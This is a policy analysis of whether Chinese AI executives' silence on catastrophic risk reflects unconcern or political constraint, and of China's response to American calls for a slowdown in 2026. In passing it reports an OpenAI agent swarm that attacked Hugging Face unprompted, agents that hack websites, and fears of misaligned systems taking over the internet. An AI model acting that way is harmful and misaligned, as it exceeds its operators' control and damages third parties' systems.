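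## What leaks, interviews and surveys add

People often say more in private than on stage, so leaks, interviews and surveys can show better than speeches whether constraint or unconcern explains the silence of Chinese AI executives. Executives who are worried but constrained should voice some of that worry when they think no official or customer is listening, while unconcerned executives should say as little about catastrophe in private as in public.

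A weakness of the test is that private worry can exceed public worry even without a Party-state. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers in American AI soften their language for the press and express fear privately, according to NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb*. A similar gap between private and public worry in China would show that something holds executives back, but not that the Party does. We would learn more from finding no gap, provided that a worried person would have spoken up in the private setting.

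### The leaked DeepSeek meeting

The most detailed evidence about any one executive is a purported transcript of an online meeting that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, held with investors in May 2026, when the company was raising outside money for the first time. The meeting lasted about four hours, and the document spread across the Chinese internet in July. The Low Down, a newsletter from the firm Momentum Works, translated 13 of the questions and answers and noted that the full document was more sensitive in places.

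Liang said DeepSeek wanted each new model to be useful to its own staff first, so that they could build the next one faster. He called this the fastest route to AGI. For now AI helped only alongside people, but he thought progress might become non-linear as AI sped up research. He saw no limit to scaling language models. When an investor asked whether AI could surpass all prior human knowledge, Liang said that within a certain range it could, and cited a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human had seen before.

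Liang was describing an early form of recursive self-improvement and making it the company's plan. He doesn't fit a common picture of Chinese AI. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, for example, took from his interview with Brian Tse that the Chinese AI community cares less than the American one about self-improvement loops and more about practical applications. That may be true of the community, but Liang has considered the mechanism that worries many American researchers, so if he is unworried, he must have some other reason than being unaware of it.

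ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, reports that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. It suggests that Liang may be less worried than others about the consequences of a race. On its face, this favours the reading that silence reflects a lack of concern, since he was speaking privately and at length about AGI.

The recording calls for caution because Liang has not confirmed it and Bloomberg could not verify the transcript. He was also raising money, and founders seldom tell investors that their product might kill everyone. Leaders of American companies have said roughly that while raising enormous sums, so fundraising does not rule out such talk. But Liang's audience did not prompt it, since none of the 13 published questions is about safety. The investors asked about chips, training data, business models and the timing of a breakthrough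 in continual learning, meaning models that keep acquiring knowledge after training.

The meeting may also have been less private than it looks. The Bloomberg report *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) lists a state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, among the backers of that funding round, but does not identify the people at the meeting. If the fund sent someone, Liang was speaking to the Party-state as well as to private investors.

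But he seems to have spoken fairly openly. According to ChinaTalk's account of the minutes, he said that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips" and that rivals therefore needed Huawei's chips more than it did. Chinese media reported that he also discussed China's reliance on Nvidia and its persistent lag behind the United States. These remarks could cause him trouble in both Washington and Beijing, so fear of officials is a poor explanation for his silence about danger in that meeting. Commercial interest is a better explanation, because investors wanted to hear about chips and had not asked about catastrophe, but a simple lack of concern would explain his silence equally well.

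In late July, after the leak, DeepSeek suspended a second funding round in which it had been seeking at least 10 billion yuan, telling some prospective investors who had expected to sign within days. People familiar with the matter told Fan and Li that it did so partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. ChinaTalk describes him as reportedly furious and says he also delayed plans for a stock market listing. This reaction makes it less likely that the transcript was simply invented, although it does not show that any particular line is accurate.

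It also shows that candour in private can do a founder harm. Other founders will have noticed and may speak less frankly in the next meeting that leaks. This gives the constraint reading some support, but the remarks that drew attention were about chips and the American lead, and neither account says that officials punished Liang. The damage also seems to have been temporary. In an article on a later wave of Chinese model releases, NDTV Profit cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion.

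The transcript is modest evidence that Liang is unconcerned. It would be much stronger evidence if an investor had asked him whether AGI could escape human control and he had dismissed the question.

### An engineer who distrusts the Americans

Liu Shengyu, one of Liang's engineers at DeepSeek, has been more forthcoming in public. On 13 September 2026 he published an essay on his personal WeChat account about working alongside machines that might soon outdo him. Irene Zhang translates long passages of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and he expected AI to match him at this within six months to a year.

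He kept working anyway. He thought that if he slacked off, or even sabotaged the training of DeepSeek's models, other companies would carry on and their models would still end his career. He wrote that with everyone so "fixated on destroying themselves", he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". He feared a future like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He therefore believed advanced AI should be open and cheap. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so, and compared Anthropic controlling AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

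Nikkei Asia later cited a DeepSeek engineer, evidently Liu, as rejecting the American call for a slowdown on these grounds. That goes a little beyond the translated passages, in which Liu argues that slowing down alone is futile, not that a joint slowdown would be wrong. He reasons like someone who races because he expects everyone else to. The reaction also seems to have surprised him. The essay drew more than 100,000 views in two days, and on 15 September he posted again to say that its purpose had not been to criticise Anthropic and that the views were his own, according to 박 (2026), in *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24.

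Liu's essay contains a rare visible case of self-censorship. He predicts that AI could greatly raise living standards, calls this outcome communism, and then breaks off, saying he worries the censors will not pass the rest. He therefore dropped the subject of communism but left in the dystopia, the arms race and the remark about self-destruction. Five days later the essay was still online, and the state-owned outlet Yicai had covered it sympathetically. Zhang adds that DeepSeek neither defended Liu nor asked him to take the essay down.

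This does not show that Chinese engineers can speak freely about AI risk. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración de la IA avanzada en EEUU* (2026) notes that Beijing and the official press had presented the American calls for a slowdown as attempts to contain China, so distrust of Anthropic was safe to express. A statement from an engineer that Anthropic was right and that DeepSeek should slow down would have been a far better test of what engineers can say.

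Distrust is a separate explanation from constraint and unconcern. A person can think AI dangerous, feel free to say so, and still refuse to slow down because he expects American companies to use the pause to entrench their lead. Neither more evidence of danger nor looser censorship would do much to change his mind. He would need to see that the limits bound Anthropic and OpenAI as tightly as DeepSeek, which he might learn from inspections. Liu would also want to know who could use advanced AI afterwards and at what price, a question about sharing benefits that safety research cannot answer.

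Other Chinese observers share this distrust. In June 2026 Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it called for laboratories to slow down or pause. Similar suspicions circulate in semi-private WeChat groups of Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, whose writer belongs to several such groups, reported how members responded to comments about DeepSeek by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Many thought he was not entirely wrong, but had left out inconvenient facts and sounded small-minded.

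At a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang told a Chinese attendee who had spent years around AI that Amodei supports limits on chip exports to China because he believes democracies should lead in a decisive technology. The man was baffled and asked whether there was really nothing else to it. Someone who assumes a hidden motive behind American policy is likely to assume one behind American warnings too. People who see a warning as a sales pitch or a trade tactic have less reason to examine the danger it describes, so their distrust can turn into unconcern.

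### What visitors heard in the laboratories

In the spring of 2026 a group of American and British AI specialists and writers toured Chinese AI companies, and several published what they heard. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes nine days of meetings at firms including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

Technicians at Moonshot made the bluntest remarks. They called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence, because the company had too little computing power for the problem to arise. One worried more about jobs than about existential risk, and defined AGI as the point at which AI could do his own job as well as he could. Their dismissal of the risk is fairly credible, because the meeting was informal and people trying to impress Western visitors had some reason to sound more responsible.

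The same visits also revealed plenty of concern about existing systems. A developer who trained agents said the hardest part was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, drawing partly on work by METR, a Western research institute that evaluates AI agents. An agent that breaks into websites is a small, current example of a system escaping its operator's control. Engineers who deal with such cases every day may come to take the larger risk seriously without being persuaded by an argument about extinction.

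Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher on the trip, found that far fewer Chinese researchers than American ones had developed opinions about long-term social risks. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he writes that his more philosophical questions met with "a simple confusion". He first attributed this to humility, then corrected the passage to say the researchers had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change.

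Lambert's correction matters because both readings assume that an executive or researcher already has a view, which he either hides or expresses by staying silent. Some people may never have formed one. If so, the political system would have had its effect years earlier, by discouraging the arguments through which people form such views. Allowing people to speak would then produce few warnings at first, though more might follow once they began to argue.

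A little evidence also fits what the constraint reading predicts. An anonymous reader who claimed to work at one of the laboratories replied to Lambert, in English on a foreign website, that superintelligence requires people mature enough to take responsibility for it. In practice, the reader wrote, an engineering mindset and "power" often overwhelm such broader perspectives. The reader added that Chinese laboratories were more tribal than Lambert had noticed, perhaps because nobody wanted to show this to a visitor. These misgivings come from a single comment, and nobody has verified who wrote it.

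China Chatbot describes another possible case. A respected Chinese policy expert told the visitors that safety researchers were concerned because ordinary individuals, not just companies, could now drive progress in advanced models. When one of the visitors asked whether open-source AI worried the expert, the expert paused, said no, and gave the official argument that open source helps poorer countries develop. The visitor gathered from private conversations on the same trip that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos would be a problem in the hands of bad actors. People thus expressed more worry about misuse of open-weight models in private than in the conference room. No such gap appeared over loss of control, which the Moonshot staff openly dismissed.

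These accounts are heavily biased towards junior people and willing hosts. Interconnected (2026), by another member of the group, describes interns as doing much of the work at the leading laboratories. Their average age is in the mid-twenties, and most are still doctoral students. They may know more than their chief executive about how a model behaves but much less about what he fears. The companies also had their own reasons for hosting the visit. A source on the Chinese side told The Beijing News that it was a good chance to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad.

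*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) provides similar but second-hand evidence from interviews. Participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a rapid surge in capability once AI improves itself. One said that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". The study calls its international comparisons speculative because it has little data. It also found similar scepticism among participants in Germany and the United Kingdom, so political constraint is not needed to explain a lack of interest in the idea.

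### What the surveys measured

Surveys reach more people, but not the executives whose silence is in question. The most useful one is Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, which covered 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. Corvino and Li ran it from 18 to 20 April 2024 on online forums open only to current students, and paid each respondent a few yuan. The table paraphrases the survey's statements. The remaining respondents in each row were neutral or unsure.

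| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.7% | 60.7% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% |
| AI may threaten the existence of the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% |
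| AI will eventually be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.6% |

People who favour talks between the two countries like to cite the 60.7 per cent of these students who thought safety required cooperation. But more of the students opposed a slowdown than supported one. Asked for the likeliest cause of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults also put AI last in answer to a nearly identical question. The two countries differed more over a pause, which between 58 and 61 per cent of Americans supported in a YouGov poll.

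Students may have censored themselves, since they used their WeChat identities to collect payment, but one result suggests that this did not distort the answers much. When students ranked the risks of AI by how much each concerned them, more put surveillance first than any other risk. Surveillance is politically sensitive in China, and students willing to say that it worried them had little reason to hide a fear of extinction.

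The survey's age is a bigger problem. It dates from April 2024, when AI systems could not yet carry out long tasks on their own, and some of these students may have changed their minds since. Some may also have joined the laboratories, which recruit from this group.

Evidence about the wider Chinese public is thinner. On The Cognitive Revolution, Tse described a survey conducted after ChatGPT's release in which the public accepted that AGI could pose an existential risk, but still wanted it developed because they thought the risks largely controllable. That is close to the position Yang Zhilin took at AGI-Next. A more recent survey by University College London found "strikingly positive" attitudes to AI in China, with fewer than 10 per cent of respondents worried that it would reduce job openings, according to South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying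 jobs*. A question about jobs reveals little about fear of catastrophe, but such general optimism means that a Chinese executive who issued a warning would face a sceptical audience.

Extinction is not a leading concern for AI researchers elsewhere either. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey, not specific to China, in which only 3 per cent of researchers said out-of-control AI worried them most, and it did not reach the top ten concerns. The figure understates how many take the risk seriously, because a researcher can think extinction possible and still name something more immediate. But if most researchers in freer countries do not bring the subject up when asked what worries them, silence among their Chinese counterparts needs less of a political explanation.

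### What policy may assume about the executives

Public speech in China is constrained, but less than outsiders often suppose. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that prudent people avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and that some prominent figures repeat messages on instruction. But experts have considerable leeway where the leadership has not settled on a view. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. In 2025 he still credited the letter, implausibly, with delaying GPT-5, though by then he preferred building stronger defences to slowing down. The leeway may have narrowed since the official press began to treat slowdown proposals as a plot against China.

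Policymakers may provisionally assume that most heads of Chinese AI companies are not hiding serious alarm. Evidence from private and informal settings mostly supports this. Liang was frank about chips and did not mention danger, Moonshot's technicians dismissed the risk over a casual meal, and students willing to complain about surveillance did not fear extinction. There is little evidence of hidden worry about loss of control beyond one anonymous comment.

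A reasonable level of confidence is about two in three, though this is a judgement and could easily be ten points too high or too low. Confidence cannot be much higher because a long private conversation has leaked from only one of the seven companies' leaders, and he was selling shares at the time. For the heads of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, the assumption rests almost entirely on what other people in the industry say. An account from someone senior who had left one of these companies, like the one Coxon gave of Anthropic, could overturn the assumption.

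Any policy that would fail badly if the executives were privately worried should account for a one-in-three chance that they are. With the illustrative numbers from the earlier example, that chance implies a 47 per cent probability that the Party-state is concerned, which is between the two estimates given there. The evidence that people in China, at least engineers and commentators, distrust American companies is stronger than the evidence for either reading of the executives' silence. An American proposal for a slowdown is therefore likely to meet that distrust, whatever the executives privately think about catastrophe.

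## Does silence support the claim that China will not slow down?

The race argument holds that the United States should not slow AI development because China will not. Its supporters can defend it on several grounds, but the version that relies on the silence of Chinese executives has five steps:

1. The heads of Chinese AI companies voice no concern about catastrophic risk.
2. Therefore they have no such concern.
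3. Therefore their companies will not slow down by choice.
4. Therefore the Party-state will not make them slow down.
5. Therefore the United States must not slow down.

The opening observation, that Chinese AI executives are silent on catastrophic risk, is nearly true. Their silence alone is weak evidence that they are unconcerned, but leaks and interviews make unconcern the likelier explanation, with a probability of about two in three. The rest of the argument is about what companies and governments will do. There is better evidence on that than silence, including how Chinese officials and state newspapers responded when an American chief executive proposed a slowdown in September 2026.

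### Who uses the race argument

On 13 September President Donald Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they create, but also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, relays Johnson's and Bessent's remarks from Reuters.

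None of these remarks mentions Chinese executives, and Trump's hardly depends on China's intentions. If whoever wins AI wins everything, the United States should race even if China has stopped. Johnson's argument does depend on China continuing, so evidence about China could in principle change his conclusion.

People who do cite Chinese executives tend to cite their ambitions, as the American Enterprise Institute did with Alibaba's plan to build superintelligence. A spending plan is at least better evidence of what a company will do than its chief executive's silence about catastrophic risk.

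The argument will soon be made to a different Congress, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill on the dangers of AI. The White House may still resist one.

### Slowing down while holding China back

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the conclusion of the race argument but accepts much of its view of China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, unprompted. Amodei feared that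 in six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not propose to stop training models. The first step of his plan was to give evaluators the same access as employees, a step Anthropic adopted alone. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

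Amodei also wanted to keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He told CBS News the next day that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) again supported coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

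These positions are consistent if chip controls give the United States a large enough lead to slow down safely. Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and urges the United States and its allies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. But chip controls also make Beijing less likely to join a slowdown. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepted the need for eventual cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

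### Critics who blame lobbying

Some American and British critics think the race argument comes more from corporate lobbying than from anything China has done. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

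The clearest case dates from 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements on the same theme. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy, and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI, and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

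This history is a reason to distrust companies that invoke China whenever someone proposes to regulate them, but their claim about China could still be true. The critics also dispute the claim on factual grounds. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, said that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They said that most of the government's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that its policy was to spread existing AI through the economy. Transformer adds that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would require.

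The two articles are less independent than they look, because Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper that Transformer's article is largely based on. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk. The articles' account of the state is still persuasive because it relies on published plans and on where the money went. It fits some companies less well. In the leaked investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder said his company plans to make AI that speeds up the next round of AI research.

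Even if the critics are right about the state, China could refuse to slow down. A government with no plan to race to AGI may refuse to limit AI development because it wants economic growth or dislikes the people asking. The September replies are a better test of whether China would refuse.

### September 2026

Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. The same weekend, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in the internet regulator's magazine, *China Cyberspace*, that some countries used the language of national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology, and that AI had become a new arena of strategic rivalry. The Insider, citing the Washington Post, presents his article as a response to the call for a slowdown, but the passages it quotes are about export controls and do not mention a slowdown. A magazine article published that weekend was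 probably finished before Amodei's essay came out. It shows what China's security establishment thought of American AI policy, but not of this proposal.

China's official reply, as reported, did not rule out a slowdown. On Monday 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance, and he called for open and inclusive development. According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security.

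Stan also quotes the commerce ministry as calling the essay proof that the United States sought technological hegemony, in remarks carried by the Global Times. The Global Times's longer articles later that week quote the Foreign Ministry instead, so the attribution is somewhat uncertain.

State newspapers were harsher. The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. China Daily, the main state newspaper in English, called the American companies' position a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and compared their proposed coordination to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, shows that the same editorial ended by urging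 the two countries to work together where neither could manage the consequences alone, and by welcoming their planned talks on AI safety.

The Global Times editorial itself argued that excluding China from global innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI development worldwide. This may have been only an attempt to score a point, but the newspaper evidently expected readers to accept that the risk was real.

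Also on 14 September, an official standards body released an updated AI safety framework, which it had drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework says that AI is showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", the process that had alarmed Amodei. It calls for vigilance in case the technology's speed and direction go beyond what people can anticipate and control. Such a document takes longer than a weekend to write, so it was almost certainly not a reply to him. That makes it more useful as evidence, because its description of the problem was not shaped by a dispute with Anthropic.

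The framework, whatever its legal force, is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Party-state sees nothing to worry about. Chinese officials rejected Amodei's proposal, while another part of the same government published a diagnosis close to his. The officials disagreed with him about the remedy and his motives.

### The company heads stay out of it

No head of the seven leading Chinese companies appears to have answered Amodei in public, although the Global Times gave them the opportunity. In three articles between 14 and 18 September, its reporters found at least ten commentators willing to criticise him by name, all of them analysts, academics or researchers at institutes. The closest thing to a reply from inside the companies was the essay by the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu, who was speaking for himself.

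This silence is odd because attacking Amodei carried no political risk once the Foreign Ministry had done so. An executive who thought the American warnings were nonsense could have pleased his government by saying so, while a worried one had an obvious reason to keep quiet. On that reasoning, the September silence is slight evidence of hidden worry, but there are more ordinary explanations. Chinese companies sell to foreign customers, need foreign chips, and have to answer Anthropic's complaints about distillation. Their heads may simply leave disputes with Washington to diplomats. If they keep quiet even when the official line makes speaking safe, we can infer even less about their beliefs from their silence on catastrophic risk.

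Their companies did carry on working. Chinese developers released 16 models in September, which is fair evidence that nobody was holding finished products back. But training a large model takes months, and most of these must have been well advanced by 12 September. To learn whether Chinese companies reacted to the call, we would need to know what they began training afterwards. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, days before Altman endorsed the slowdown, so releasing models is compatible with wanting a joint limit on them.

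These companies probably will not slow down by choice, because they are behind, and a company that is behind has little reason to stop alone, whatever its chief executive thinks about extinction. The executives' silence adds almost no evidence for this conclusion.

### What the companies want and what the state will do

Even if every Chinese executive wanted to go as fast as possible, the Party-state could overrule them, as it overruled Jack Ma. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, notes that Chinese models must pass government reviews of safety and content before release, although the reviews do not cover later changes. These reviews do not limit training, so a real slowdown would need new rules. The government has the power to enforce such rules, since it can already keep its most powerful businessmen from speaking.

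The events of September also show that executives' statements can be a poor guide to their country's policy. That month the heads of three leading American AI companies said publicly that development should slow, and the president dismissed the idea. A Chinese analyst who relied on those statements to predict American policy would have expected a slowdown. Predicting Chinese policy from the silence of Chinese executives involves the same kind of inference, with less evidence.

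Beijing might also limit AI development for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects complaints from Chinese economists, scientists and officials about wasted investment, exaggerated claims and lost jobs. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had said in 2023 that repeatedly developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications, was a tremendous waste of social resources. Li already had a large model and would have gained from having fewer competitors. Still, he publicly criticised the rush to build models, citing waste rather than danger.

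Fu does not conclude that China will slow down. The article ends with the possibility that Xi will press ahead because rivalry with Washington matters more to him than caution at home.

### What Beijing turned down

Official refusals are stronger evidence for the race argument than executives' silence, because officials, unlike executives, can decide whether China slows down. How much stronger depends on what the officials refused. Amodei asked democracies to slow down among themselves, continue denying China advanced chips, and seek an agreement with Beijing while keeping their lead. He did not offer China equal limits. The Chinese government had good reason to reject that package whether it would gladly accept equal limits or would never accept any.

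An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose there is an even chance that Beijing is open to a reciprocal slowdown, in which both countries accept the same limits. Suppose also that Beijing would certainly reject Amodei's package if it is not open to a slowdown, and that if it is open, it would reject the package seven times in ten and otherwise make a counter-offer. A rejection then lowers the chance that Beijing is open from 50 to 41 per cent. That nine-point drop is larger than the one the executives' silence justified in the earlier example, which was about five points at most unless the state's views closely followed the executives'.

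Suppose that the United States offered equal limits and Beijing refused. An open government might still refuse three times in ten because it did not trust the offer. The chance that it was open would fall from 50 to 23 per cent. Refusing a fair offer would be far more informative than the refusals of September, though 23 per cent is still just above the one-in-five threshold for a slowdown that the United States can check and reverse.

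The Chinese complaints suggest which changes to the proposal might matter. *China Daily* objected that a global safety framework that left China out was not global, Guo objected to confrontation, and Xiang objected to the chip controls. The United States could meet each of these objections by changing its offer. Other Chinese critics objected to the people making the offer, and they would be harder to satisfy. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the *Global Times* that the American companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. The *Global Times* noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by listing its shares. Even equal limits would keep Anthropic near the front of the industry, and a Chinese official who thought this was their purpose would have reason to refuse them.

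### The Hong Kong forum

By late November, Amodei's second essay had proposed, among other rules, that companies wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Chinese AI scholars discussed the American calls to slow down soon afterwards at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. On 3 December, Kanchwala (2026) reported their remarks in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post.

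"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises the government on AI strategy. He thought regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry, but he favoured restrictions on systems that could exceed the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful figures with vested interests. He considered AI an engineering system that people build and can control, like an airliner. Civil aviation has strict safety rules and still innovates. He wanted the law to require companies to report incidents, and he wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

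The headline was accurate, because both men rejected a general slowdown. But Gao would restrict much the same kind of system that worries Amodei, and Gong's compulsory reports resemble Amodei's proposal that companies disclose serious incidents. Countries could begin an agreement with these measures without calling it a slowdown.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the session, raised a problem for Gao's approach by warning that even leading developers might not foresee when a model would exceed its limits. If so, a ban on systems that rewrite their own goals cannot work by itself, because a developer may discover the ability only after training the system. The developer would have to stop regularly to test, which would slow development. Gao may therefore have endorsed an aim that requires some of the delay he opposes.

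All three men advise the state or work in institutions close to it, and none runs a company, so their remarks are better evidence of what the Party-state is prepared to consider than of what executives think. The remarks are also fairly credible, because speakers at a forum on cooperation could have stopped at "development is paramount" without offending anyone in Beijing.

### Would China decline an equal offer too?

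Those who expect China to refuse even a reciprocal slowdown can make a good case from the September replies. Beijing's spokesmen could have said that China would accept limits if the United States did too and lifted the chip controls. That offer would have carried little risk and embarrassed Washington, since Trump had already rejected a slowdown. None of the reported replies included it. Chinese officials have warned for years about losing control of AI, and governments interested in a bargain usually say what they want in return.

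China's progress in closing the gap with America also gives it a reason to continue. Hajdari cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March. He remarks that countries do not usually agree to slow down in such circumstances. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in spring 2026, more than the American share, according to figures quoted in the Global Times. A joint slowdown would stop China just short of the lead, when its strategy seems to be working.

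The lack of a Chinese counter-offer is only weak evidence that China does not want a slowdown, because the timing may explain it. Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington on 24 September, and officials preparing for talks have reason not to announce their terms ten days early in reply to a businessman's essay. The narrowing gap between Chinese and American AI is stronger evidence. A government that expects to overtake its rival soon has less to gain from a joint limit, unless it fears that continued development would endanger both countries.

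*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is the best collection of evidence that Chinese leaders do have such fears. The April memo comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, and lists statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" in AI would lead to a "grey rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. China's ambassador told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. An official report of a Party meeting in July 2024 listed AI risks alongside biological hazards and natural disasters.

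MIRI has a cause to promote and selected these statements to show that cooperation is possible. Its memo also predates the September replies. But it establishes that senior officials have described loss of control as a real danger since at least 2023, in speeches where they did not have to mention it. They have kept doing so. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned politicians and business leaders in Dalian of the "increasingly prominent" risk of losing control of technology, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*.

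But China asks for governance, rules or coordination in almost all the official statements in the memo, and it does not offer to limit the pace of its own development in any of them. Ding came closest, because he named competition between countries as the cause of the danger. Such statements also commit a government to little. China can call for a global framework under the United Nations, where it has many friends, without giving anything up. Xi's agreement with Joe Biden in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons was more specific, but it restricted one use of AI and not the pace of development.

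China would probably refuse a general slowdown if the United States proposed one now, even on equal terms. It would be more likely to accept narrower limits, such as the ones Gao and Gong described. Both judgements rest on statements by officials and their advisers, and would change little if every Chinese chief executive had spent the year warning about extinction. Nobody has tested the first judgement, because Trump opposes slowing down and his officials have had no reciprocal slowdown to offer.

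### Must the United States race if China does?

The last step in the race argument also requires the premise that slowing down would be worse for the United States than the risk of carrying on. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that people assert the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it. They seldom say which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long, or how a slightly better model would result in military domination.

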